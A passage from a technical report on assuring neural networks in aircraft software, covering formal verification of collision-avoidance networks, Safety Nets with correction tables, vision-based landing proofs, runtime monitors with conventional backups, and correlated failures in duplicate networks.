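At 32 bits, the difference was less than one ten-thousandth of the allowance. The second network, which estimates the loads on an aircraft, did equally well on the embedded processor.

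These results cover only the inputs that Valot and colleagues tried, which numbered 4,288 for the weight estimator. If those inputs were independent, then by the 3/n rule up to about 7 in 10,000 other inputs could exceed the allowance, although the wide margin makes this unlikely. Valot and colleagues leave a proof for all inputs to future work. Their code-generation tools could not handle the weight estimator's design, so they built its flight version by hand. They also derived allowances for networks that detect objects in images, but did not test those allowances on such a network.

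This evidence probably carries over better than anything else in the development file. The size of the rounding differences depends on the network, the compiler and the processor, not on whether a pilot or an autopilot uses the answer. Steering might require a tighter performance limit, but the margin is large enough to allow one. If the maker moves the network to a different computer for its new role, however, the maker has to assess the effect of the change, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

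### Arguing from three properties

The FAA and NASA are considering another route for software that existing standards do not fit. Instead of working through a fixed list of objectives, the applicant argues that the product has three Overarching Properties:

- Intent: the specified behaviour correctly and completely captures what is wanted.
- Correctness: the product does what its specification requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
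- Innocuity: any part of the product that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The applicant has to support every premise of each claim with evidence. The rest of the aircraft's software can still follow DO-178C.

A team from GE tested this method for the FAA on a learned component. Its earlier study used a DAL D function with minor failure effects and simple operating conditions. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) then examined a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway centreline after touchdown. It assumed the system was DAL A and considered versions with and without a human who could override it. Together, the two studies come close to testing this report's question directly, because the same team applied the same kind of argument first at DAL D and then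 at DAL A.

A network can give a wrong answer for an ordinary image that differs from its training images, and it has no other information that would reveal the mistake. Paul and colleagues concluded that requirements on the network alone could not control this. They gave the design three cameras, each feeding its own perception unit, and required the flight management system to report a failure when all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. They then rewrote the innocuity argument so that it could include protection elsewhere in the system. They also decided to treat any network output that could contribute to a higher-level failure as a failure condition, even if it fell within the network's normal accuracy.

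So more evidence of the kind used for DAL D would not have been enough, because part of the claim moved from the network to the system around it. Even with complete documentation of the network, the landing aid's maker would still need to write a new argument before the network could steer the aircraft.

The new argument has weak points of its own. If two of the three networks make the same mistake, they will agree and nothing will trigger the announcement. Announcing a failure also doesn't stop the aircraft safely when nobody is there to respond. Another requirement, that the training data cover all known input variations that could affect the output, doesn't address unknown variations. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove anyone has identified every failure condition.

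They have also not yet supplied the evidence for their premises. They used a small public network trained on about 179,000 images from a flight simulator. All the images show one runway from a camera on the right wing, although the design also has cameras on the nose and left wing. The network's mean squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions. This material is reasonable for working out the form of an argument, but not for approving a DAL A system. Paul and colleagues list several open questions, including how to give a network a failure probability like that of a conventional sensor.

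### Whether more rigour means fewer failures

The main objection is that nobody has shown how much a given amount of development work reduces the failure rate. Each step from level D to C, C to B and B to A lowers the FAA's ceiling by a factor of 100, while the number of DO-178C objectives rises by 36, 7 and 2. Level A also adds 12 independent checks to level B's 18, but no calculation shows that these additions make software a hundred times safer. Regulators chose the ceilings and the objectives separately and matched them by judgment.

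The UK's Military Aviation Authority warns in *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) that the differences between AI and traditional software, especially in low-level requirements, may create risks that are hard to quantify in a safety case. It says it can't yet prescribe a solution that doesn't involve the architecture of the surrounding system.

Airliners have relied on level A software for decades, and accidents caused by coding errors are very rare. Defenders of development assurance usually cite this record, and it is good evidence that the whole approach works. But that approach includes backup systems, pilots, cautious engineers and code that reviewers can read, as well as DO-178C. We can't tell from the record how well the process would work without readable code.

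A better defence, from Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, is that the process gives grounds for believing a program has no dangerous faults, rather than for estimating its failure rate. This argument works for a short handwritten program but is much less convincing for a network known to make errors.

For learned components, I think the process serves a narrower purpose, which is to make the measurements believable. It can show that the test images were new, that the labels were accurate, that the team did not test a hundred networks and report only the best, and that the aircraft carries the version that passed. Without those assurances, a measured error rate of one in a thousand might really be one in a hundred. The assurances make the measured rate more credible, but they do not make the network more accurate.

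Regulators could test part of this link directly. Before a review, someone could plant 200 wrong labels in the landing aid's data and count how many the team's checks caught. If they caught 190, the regulator would have a measured detection rate for that type of error rather than a general impression of rigour. The rate would be optimistic if planted errors were easier to spot than natural ones, and it would not apply to conditions that everyone had forgotten to include. But the test would be inexpensive, and a DAL D project would be a good place to try it.

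This kind of support may be enough at DAL C, where test results and a modest flight record can provide much of the evidence. At DAL A, flight hours add almost no evidence, so the maker would need to be about 95% confident in the system before its first flight. No one has shown that following the W-shaped process, at any level of rigour, justifies that much confidence in a network.

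## What mathematical proof and exhaustive checking can show

A mathematical proof could provide that confidence before the first flight, because it covers every input in a stated region, including the untested inputs between test images, which concerned Neogi. The proof remains just as useful when a function becomes more critical, as long as the network and the region of inputs stay the same.

### How to prove something about a network

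To get a proof, an engineer specifies a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in that region. A verification tool then searches the region for a counterexample, an input whose output breaks the condition. The tool finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

Many networks consist mainly of weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so its output is max(0, x). Here is a tiny network with one input, x, two ReLUs, a and b, and one output, y:

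a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

Suppose the input x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the engineer wants to prove that the output y never exceeds 1.5. Testing x at −1, 0 and 1 gives outputs of 1, 0 and 1. All three are below the limit, but infinitely many inputs remain untested.

An exact solver treats the two states of each ReLU as separate cases, because the network is a linear equation within each case. If x is positive, a equals x and b is zero, so y is at most 1. If x is negative, a is zero and b equals −x, so y is again at most 1. The two ReLUs can't both be positive, and both are zero only when x is zero, so the condition holds. However, every extra ReLU doubles the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has about 2 × 10^90 cases, so a practical solver has to eliminate nearly all of them without examining them.

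The other main method, over-approximation, passes the whole range of inputs through the network at once. In the example, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. This range is too wide because the tool treats a and b as independent, although they can't both be large. The range includes values above 1.5, so the result is inconclusive. The tool could split the range of x at zero and treat each half separately, which gives a maximum of 1 in both. Or it could keep track of how a and b depend on x. Over this range, a is never more than (x + 1)/2 and b is never more than (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1 for every x, so the proof succeeds without any splitting.

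A correctly written tool that uses over-approximation will never prove a false property, though it may fail to prove a true one. The strongest current tools over-approximate with linear bounds, split the problem into smaller cases, and run on graphics processors.

### Collision avoidance: from table to network

Aircraft collision avoidance became the standard test case for these methods because its designers wanted a neural network to replace a large table. The ACAS X systems choose their advice from a precomputed table that scores each possible instruction in each situation. Designers calculate the scores by weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of needless alerts. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. For ACAS Xu, the version for drones, designers thinned out the table by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeded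 2 GB and needed at least 4 GB of memory to run. A current flight management computer from GE Aerospace has 512 MB.

Researchers therefore trained networks to imitate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each has 300 ReLUs and takes five measurements: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which network to use. That network then scores five options: carry on, turn weakly left, turn weakly right, turn strongly left or turn strongly right. For a similar system, *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that networks cut storage by a factor of 1,000 and performed about as well as the table in simulation.

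Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none had failed and all were independent, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 2 in a million encounters. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that certain faults did not exist. Their solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear constraints. It starts with a trial solution that may violate the rule for some ReLUs, then tries to repair them one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only after five attempts on the same ReLU. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

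They checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and some on only one.

| Property | Checks | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and slower: "carry on" scores well | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Same situation: "carry on" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "carry on" (two properties) | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
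| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left: "carry on" or weak left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three other consistency checks | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The first row alone took about 110 hours of computing. The second row is more worrying because the property failed on 35 of 36 networks. The failures were later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. That judgement may well be right, but people relaxed the requirement after seeing the result. A regulator would want the list of properties settled before anyone runs the solver, and a good reason for any later change.

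Even proving ten properties would not prove that the aircraft never collide, because each piece of advice changes the geometry of the encounter and therefore the next piece of advice. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no proof covered every starting position. Julian and Kochenderfer had shown one way to get such a proof in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). They used verification tools to bound the network's advice in each region, then worked out every way an encounter could unfold if both aircraft stayed within set limits on how they move. They proved simplified horizontal and vertical systems safe, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they loosened the limits.

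*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the network and the aircraft's motion together and found the prototype unsafe. The analysis worked backwards through the encounter (cited in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, 2025). A network can therefore have many proved properties and still be part of an unsafe system. The same could be true of the landing aid once it steers the aircraft.

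### What verification tools can handle now

An annual competition measures progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. Three tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, including those that Reluplex had failed to answer, within the limit of 116 seconds each. The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the problem sets.

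| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, a newer type of image network | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
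| Photograph classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every question about VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but left more than a third open for networks 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty also depends on the type of network and the region of inputs each question covers. For VGG-16, the questions concern small changes to the pixels of individual photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. For ACAS Xu, one question can cover every encounter with a distant, slower aircraft. Tools can now verify networks with over 100 million parameters, but a regulator can conclude little from that without knowing the size of the region.

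The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the main part of the 2026 competition. The winner gave one such answer, and another tool gave 94. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. An applicant would need to show that the proved result has enough margin to cover the rounding differences that Valot and colleagues measured on aircraft hardware.

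An applicant who wants credit for a proof would therefore have to show that the tool that produced it is dependable, which is hard for a large and fast-changing program. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, was written largely by an AI coding agent over two months and gave no wrong answers. The organisers eventually want tools to output a proof that a separate program can check. Engineers could then qualify a small checker by conventional means instead of having to trust the tool.

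### Safety Nets: a network and a list of its mistakes

For collision avoidance, there is a stronger option than proving selected properties, which is to check the network against the entire table. The German Aerospace Center did this in its August 2026 study, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. A Safety Net is a network paired with a table of its known errors. Engineers build it in three steps:

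1. They train the network on every entry in the original table. They keep no separate test set, because the network will never have to deal with an entry it has not seen, and memorising is the aim.
2. They run the trained network on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
3. Wherever the two differ, they store the situation and the correct advice in a correction table.

In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest entry in the original table and uses the network only if the correction table has nothing for that entry. The combination therefore matches the original table at every entry, however inaccurate the network is, though a less accurate network needs a larger correction table. The study argues that this meets EASA's learning-assurance objective on generalisation with an error of exactly zero.

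The study used HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. In the study, networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units gave the best balance of sizes. Training the networks only to pick the best advice, rather than to reproduce every score, also helped.

| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
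| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Reduction from 4 GiB | About 860 times | About 18 times |

(A MiB is about 5% more than a megabyte, and a GiB is 1,024 MiB.)

Both systems would fit on current avionics. But the 4 GiB in the last row is misleading because it is the size of the ACAS Xu table, not of the much smaller tables that these networks replaced. HCAS and VCAS have only five and nine possible instructions, so the best one for each entry fits in one byte. If the entries are in a fixed order, the program can calculate each entry's position without storing the situations. The complete HCAS table would then take about 2 MiB and the VCAS table about 35 MiB, which makes both smaller than the Safety Nets meant to compress them.

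The study estimates that a more compact correction table would cut the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. The same change could not make the HCAS total smaller than the plain table, because the HCAS networks alone are already larger than that. The experiment therefore shows that the method gives correct answers, but not yet that it saves much memory.

### How far the guarantee extends

The guarantee covers only the entries in the table, not the situations between them. In HCAS, the entries for the direction of the other aircraft are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift that direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 20,000 feet, this moves the aircraft's assumed position almost 1,600 feet to one side. The original systems interpolate between neighbouring entries, so their scores change smoothly, whereas the Safety Net jumps from one entry to the next. The study leaves a guarantee for situations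 between entries to future work.

Earlier work by Damour and colleagues in 2021 did cover the gaps. They divided the situations into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools, including Reluplex, to check that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Any box that failed went into the correction table. However, they covered only one value of the time to closest approach and one speed for each aircraft. The networks agreed with the table in 95.4% to 95.8% of cases. Unlike in VCAS, the networks were larger than the correction tables, taking up 122 to 218 MB compared with 39 to 162 kB.

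HCAS also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), while the real standard covers 0 to 600 knots. VCAS ignores climbs and descents faster than 6,000 feet per minute, although the standard goes up to 10,000. The study estimates that with the full ranges, each HCAS network would have to cover about 1.2 billion entries instead of 54,000, or more than 20,000 times as many. The increase for VCAS would be about thirtyfold.

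If the full horizontal system still used 40 networks and they still got 0.35% of entries wrong, the correction table would have about 170 million entries. At 21 bytes each, enough for five measurements and one instruction, the table would need 3.5 GB, seven times the memory of the GE computer. Tighter packing would shrink the table, but the networks would probably also have to be considerably more accurate for it to fit.

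These limits do not depend on criticality. If engineers completed the check for the full system, it would count for as much at DAL A as at DAL D. They would still have to show that the original table gives safe advice, since a Safety Net reproduces any errors in the table. The assurance would come mainly from the check and from the conventional code that looks up corrections, while the network would only save space.

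### Why a camera has no such table

The method works because the table is a complete specification. It gives the right answer for every entry, so a computer can compare all 36.5 million VCAS entries with the network's output. The landing aid has no such specification. Nobody has a list of all images that contain a runway, and engineers use a network largely because they cannot write a rule that separates those images from all others.

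Making the list would be impossible even for tiny pictures. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. In the competition's questions about vision transformers, each number could move up or down by one brightness step out of 255. Covering every possible image would take about 10^6,473 regions of that size. Nearly all would contain only noise, but someone would have to identify the ones that contain runways, which is the task the network was trained to do.

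*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that, without a specification, assurance of a network often comes down in practice to its performance on held-out data. Researchers who want proofs about vision usually settle for proving robustness to slight changes in the image. Robustness is useful, but it concerns consistency rather than correctness, so a network that answered "no runway" to every image would be perfectly robust.

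Some functions fall between these extremes. For the competition, Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. There is no table of right answers for these networks either, but engineers know some properties their estimates must have. For example, certain readings must put the estimate within a certain range, and a steady change in a reading should move the estimate in a known direction. The leading tools resolved all 62 such properties, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. Partial specifications like these could support approval at higher criticality if they cover every dangerous error.

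### Proofs about landing and taxiing

The verification work closest to the landing aid is *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026), from the air-taxi maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence. It examines a network that reports whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach, and checks whether a small camera movement could change the network's answer. If the scene is flat, a formula gives the value of each pixel for any camera position, and a verification tool can use linear limits on these values. These limits exclude many images that no camera movement could produce but that a simple limit on pixel changes would include.

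The method could certify only 16% of the test images for shifts of up to 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree. An aircraft approaching at 70 knots moves about 6 metres between frames at six frames a second, and its nose can easily pitch by more than a degree. The network may still handle the other images correctly, because a proof can fail just because the limits on the pixels are slightly too wide. The designers had also not trained the network for robustness. But the result falls far short of what steering would require, and larger movements are harder to certify. On a simple network that reads handwritten digits, the certified share fell from 76% of images at 1 degree of sideways rotation to 25% at 5 degrees and none at 10.

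The proofs assume a flat scene, an unobstructed view, and a camera whose distortion is fully known. A runway is nearly flat, but the trees and buildings around it are not. The proofs also start from real photographs, so they don't cover runways or types of weather missing from the test images.

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) creates the missing specification, but only for flat objects of known shape, such as runway markings and traffic signs. The method uses the object's shape and the camera's properties to calculate the exact image the camera should produce from each position. It then trains a network to recover the position from the image, with a guaranteed limit on the network's error that also holds for images outside the training set.

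This is a much stronger result than robustness because it limits how wrong the answer can be. It holds only if the whole marking is visible, the image is pure black and white, the camera is within a set range of positions, and different positions produce different images. The real image must also differ from the calculated one by no more than a set number of pixels. Rubber deposits, snow or a shadow across the markings could change more pixels than that, and the guarantee would then no longer apply. Santa Cruz and colleagues tested the method on synthetic images and on real images of a traffic sign taken with a special type of camera, so they have not yet shown how often images of a worn runway would stay within the limit.

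*LARD 2.0* (2026) describes work by Kouvaros and colleagues that guarantees the robustness of networks for finding reference points on a runway, which software uses to calculate the aircraft's position. It also points out that research on vision-based landing typically uses private data or a single simulator, and rarely describes its operational design domain (ODD) in detail. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge which real landing approaches a proof covers.

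The aircraft taxiing controller in the competition illustrates a third approach, in which a second network generates images in place of the camera. The combined network needs only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the appearance of the scene. A tool can search four inputs far more thoroughly than thousands of pixels, and nine of the tools settled all 60 questions. But the proofs cover only the images that the second network can generate. If it never learned to produce a wet taxiway at dusk, the proofs omit that case without warning.

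Both methods work by replacing real images with a model of them. No proof can show that the model is accurate, so engineers have to compare it with images from actual flights. The number of flights limits their confidence in the model, just as it would limit their confidence in the network if they tested it directly.

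## What monitors, backups and duplicate networks can show

If engineers cannot prove that a network finds runways, they may still be able to stop its mistakes from harming the aircraft. They can keep the network at a low DAL and have a simple conventional monitor hand control to a conventional backup when the aircraft crosses a limit. Most of the safety case then depends on software that engineers can trace and test in the usual way.

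Control engineers call this the simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. They trace its use in aerospace to Sha, who wrote in 2001 about using simplicity to control complexity. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the architecture aims to limit the learned controller's authority, not to make the controller fully verifiable.

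### The switching logic, step by step

The standards body ASTM International published the design as standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard is mainly for drones, but it may also apply to crewed aircraft. Suppose the landing aid's network steers a light aircraft at 70 knots towards a runway 30 metres wide. A satellite receiver measures the aircraft's position without using the camera, and the backup is an automatic go-around, which levels the wings, adds power and climbs away.

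1. The network estimates the sideways distance from the centreline and sends a steering command.
2. An input manager checks the data that the monitor and backup will use. It rejects impossible values, such as a position that jumps 20 metres sideways in a sixth of a second.
3. The monitor compares the satellite position with two limits. The outer limit, or bound, is the edge of the runway, 15 metres from the centreline. The inner limit is the trigger threshold.
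4. While the aircraft is inside the threshold, a switch passes the network's commands to the controls.
5. When the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor selects the backup and the switch passes only the backup's commands. In the version that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes, the backup calculates a safe response continuously, so one is always ready.
6. If the aircraft crosses the outer bound anyway, the whole system has failed.

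The monitor may return control to the network once the aircraft is back within the threshold, but ASTM warns against switching rapidly back and forth. A landing aid would do better to complete the go-around.

The threshold must be close enough to the centreline for the backup to act in time, but far enough away that errors in measured position rarely trigger it. If the aircraft drifts sideways at 3 metres per second, the monitor takes one second to confirm the drift, and the backup takes two more to stop it, the aircraft will drift another 9 metres after crossing the threshold. To keep the aircraft within 15 metres of the centreline, the threshold can therefore be no more than 6 metres from it. But if the satellite position has a standard error of 3 metres, about one reading in 22 will be beyond 6 metres even when the aircraft is centred. The maker needs a better receiver, a faster backup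 or a wider runway, or it must accept many unnecessary go-arounds.

The monitor, switch and backup must have the DAL of the function they protect. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a DAL A function, which needs all three at level A. The network can have a lower level, although ASTM says designers should not use the method to make up for a badly designed network. One aim of the standard is to let makers upgrade the network after approval with little new certification work. This would make retraining the landing aid much less of a setback, because the safety case would depend less on the old version's record.

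### What the monitor may miss

An accident requires a dangerous network error and a monitor that misses it, or a backup that fails when needed. If the backup always works, the calculation is:

hazard rate = rate of dangerous network errors × chance that the monitor misses an error, given that one has occurred

Suppose the network makes a dangerous error on one approach in 1,000, and each flight hour includes one approach. The network alone would then be exactly at the ceiling for minor failures. The table shows how reliably the monitor must catch these errors to meet the ceilings for more severe grades. The last column applies the 3/n rule to the monitor's record of catching errors.

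| Failure condition | Largest share of errors the monitor may miss | Errors it must catch without a miss, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a million | 3 million |

At one error per 1,000 approaches, the fleet needs 300,000 approaches to produce 300 errors, which equals the number of failure-free flight hours that the major ceiling required without a monitor. The same is true of the other rows. Splitting the risk into two factors therefore saves no flying if engineers have to measure both in service. Engineers can save flying by planting errors in a simulator, where three million trials are practical, or by relying on level A development of a simple monitor. Planted errors, however, test the monitor only on the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

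The words "given that one has occurred" are essential because a monitor that rarely fails can still fail when the network does. Suppose that in a million approaches the network makes 1,000 dangerous errors and the monitor fails on only 11 approaches. If ten of those 11 failures come in low sun that also causes network errors, ten errors will get through. The hazard rate is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the catastrophic ceiling. The next table assumes that the monitor otherwise misses one error in a million.

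| Share of network errors that also blind the monitor | Hazard rate per flight hour | Multiple of the catastrophic ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11 in a billion | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |

A weakness that a system and its monitor share in 1% of errors is barely acceptable for a major failure condition and far from acceptable for a catastrophic one. A successful DAL C project with a monitor is therefore little evidence of whether the same pair would be safe enough at DAL A.

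Improving the network doesn't necessarily help either. If retraining removes half of the network's errors, but the monitor would have caught all of those, the same number still get through, and the chance that the monitor misses any given error doubles.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Some monitors check the network's input or output instead of the aircraft's position. An input filter compares each camera image with the training images and rejects the image if it looks too different. Cima and colleagues treat such a check as essential for any guarantee on new data.

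Networks can also estimate their own uncertainty, but that estimate is least reliable when the image is unfamiliar. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, by Valentin, Katz and colleagues, warns that a network may then give a badly wrong answer with low stated uncertainty. The team's 2025 design checks the network's output with a method that satellite receivers use to find a faulty signal. The network marks the four corners of the runway in the image and attaches an uncertainty to each. Conventional software estimates the aircraft's position and attitude by finding the best fit to the four marks, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and measures the mismatch. If the mismatch is too large for the stated uncertainties, the system rejects the estimate.

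In one case, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible aircraft position fitted both that end and the correct near end, so the check exposed the error. The team then added the same 184-metre error to the images in its validation set, and the check clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones. If it caught the error in all 1,261 images, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate below about 1 in 420. That would meet the landing aid's major ceiling if every error were of this kind. The estimate does not cover unfamiliar images or the mistakes the network would make by itself.

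The geometric check also cannot detect errors that are perfectly correlated across the runway's four corners, as the team acknowledges. The corners supply eight numbers, and solving for the aircraft's position and attitude takes six, which leaves only two to check against. If the network locks onto a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners fit perfectly and the check passes, even though the result would lead the aircraft to the wrong runway.

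The false alarm rate depends on how accurate the network's stated uncertainties are. The team found its network slightly overconfident and suggested increasing the stated uncertainties by about 20%. If engineers skipped that correction and set the check to reject one good image in 1,000, errors 20% larger than stated would make it reject about one in 120. Over an approach of 360 images, the expected number of false alarms would rise from 0.36 to about three. A manufacturer could require several rejections in a row before the aircraft goes around, but that would slow the response to real errors.

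The runway-alignment design by Paul and colleagues in 2026 also puts an input filter before each network. Their requirements set no limit on how often the filter may miss an unfamiliar image, and a filter can't stop a network's errors on ordinary-looking images. In their hazard assessment, losing the steering information is as catastrophic as getting it wrong, so even a filter that rejected every bad image wouldn't prevent a catastrophe unless something else could steer.

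### A sign classifier goes from DAL D to DAL C

The closest published example of a learned component moving up an assurance level is a system that reads runway signs, from Dmitriev's group at the Technical University of Munich. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) began with a theoretical argument in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, treating the trained network as the software's detailed requirements. Since DO-178C sets no objectives for detailed requirements at level D, they concluded that a network could satisfy every objective that applies at that level.

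The group then built a classifier that shows signs to the pilot. According to TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics' *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, it reached 99% precision (the share of its detections that were correct) on a test set in which a fifth of the images were real and the rest came from a flight simulator.

For level C, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, gave the system the more serious job of warning the crew or braking when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission. They kept the original network and its functional requirements, and added a second network and a monitor that compares the two. They left both networks at level D and argued that two such networks, if sufficiently different, form a level C system when combined with the monitor.

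| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, one stage | Faster R-CNN, two stages |
| Feature-extracting layers | 19 | 50 |
| Training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |

Different people also developed the two networks. The monitor passes on a sign only if both networks classify it the same way and the boxes they draw around it overlap enough. The area the boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, must be at least 0.32. Two boxes of the same size, with one shifted sideways by half its width, score 0.33 and would pass.

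Of the 23 extra objectives that the team analysed for level C, it met 14 directly, covered four by testing the network model instead of the finished code, and justified five by the design. Those five include tracing detailed requirements and running every code statement in tests. The second network thus took the place of evidence that no one could produce about the first. The DAL D evidence carried over only as evidence for a DAL D part.

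The study does not count the signs that both networks misread in the same way, and the rest of the analysis depends on that count. The team chose the 0.32 threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, not to limit undetected errors. If an average one-hour flight passes two signs, as Pai assumed, meeting the ceiling for major failure conditions requires a joint error rate of at most 5 in a million signs. By the 3/n rule, a test would need 600,000 independent signs without a joint error to show this. The study's data table covers 552 images, and a test on that many images without a joint error would limit the rate only to about 1 in 180.

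The images also came from a narrow range of conditions. The requirements specified pictures taken 10 to 16 metres from the sign, and an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers 16 metres in about a second. Dmitriev and colleagues deferred work on detecting unfamiliar images and on a third version for autonomous taxiing at DAL B or A. They also did not build the code for the aircraft's computer.

EASA does not allow the level of items inside a learned component to be lowered, so the project could not leave both networks at level D under EASA's rules. The practical effect might be limited, because the team found no equivalent in EASA's guidance for the traceability and coverage objectives for which it relied on the second network. The maker would have to complete level C learning assurance for each network under EASA's approach, but could still compare their outputs as extra protection.

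### Separate development and shared mistakes

EASA's caution has experimental support that long predates neural networks in aircraft. The practice of writing several versions of a program and taking a vote on their outputs dates from 1978. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested its central assumption with 27 versions written independently from the same specification. According to Ganssle, each version ran through a million tests.

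If versions failed independently, each once in 10,000 tests, any given pair would fail together once in 100 million tests. Twenty-seven versions form 351 pairs, so a million tests would produce about 3.5 joint failures. Knight and Leveson found so many more joint failures than a similar calculation predicted that they rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Knight and Leveson limited that conclusion to the one problem their programmers had solved. Supporters of the method still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Duplicates can still help, because many errors were not shared, but no one can simply multiply their failure rates. Butler and Finelli added in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent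 failures at the rates that matter for critical systems.

Language models have made it cheap to write extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with generating many from one specification. Cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming, but reducing it doesn't solve the problem that Knight and Leveson found.

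Figures that Paul and colleagues reported in 2026 suggest that networks trained on different images do no better than programmers when their data sets have the same gap. They compared networks of the same design, each trained on images from one set of conditions. None of the three below was trained on night images. The error is the sum of the squared errors in the aircraft's sideways position and heading.

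| Training images | Error in the same conditions | Error at night | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 103.4 | 45 times |
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 68.9 | 21 times |
| Overcast | 1.2 | 78.5 | 67 times |

All three networks became much worse in the same conditions, although they had no training images in common. The figures are averages, so they don't show how often two networks were wrong on the same image or whether their wrong answers agreed. Comparing the networks' answers would catch errors in different directions. The networks also shared a design and a simulated runway, which probably makes them more alike than two products from different companies.

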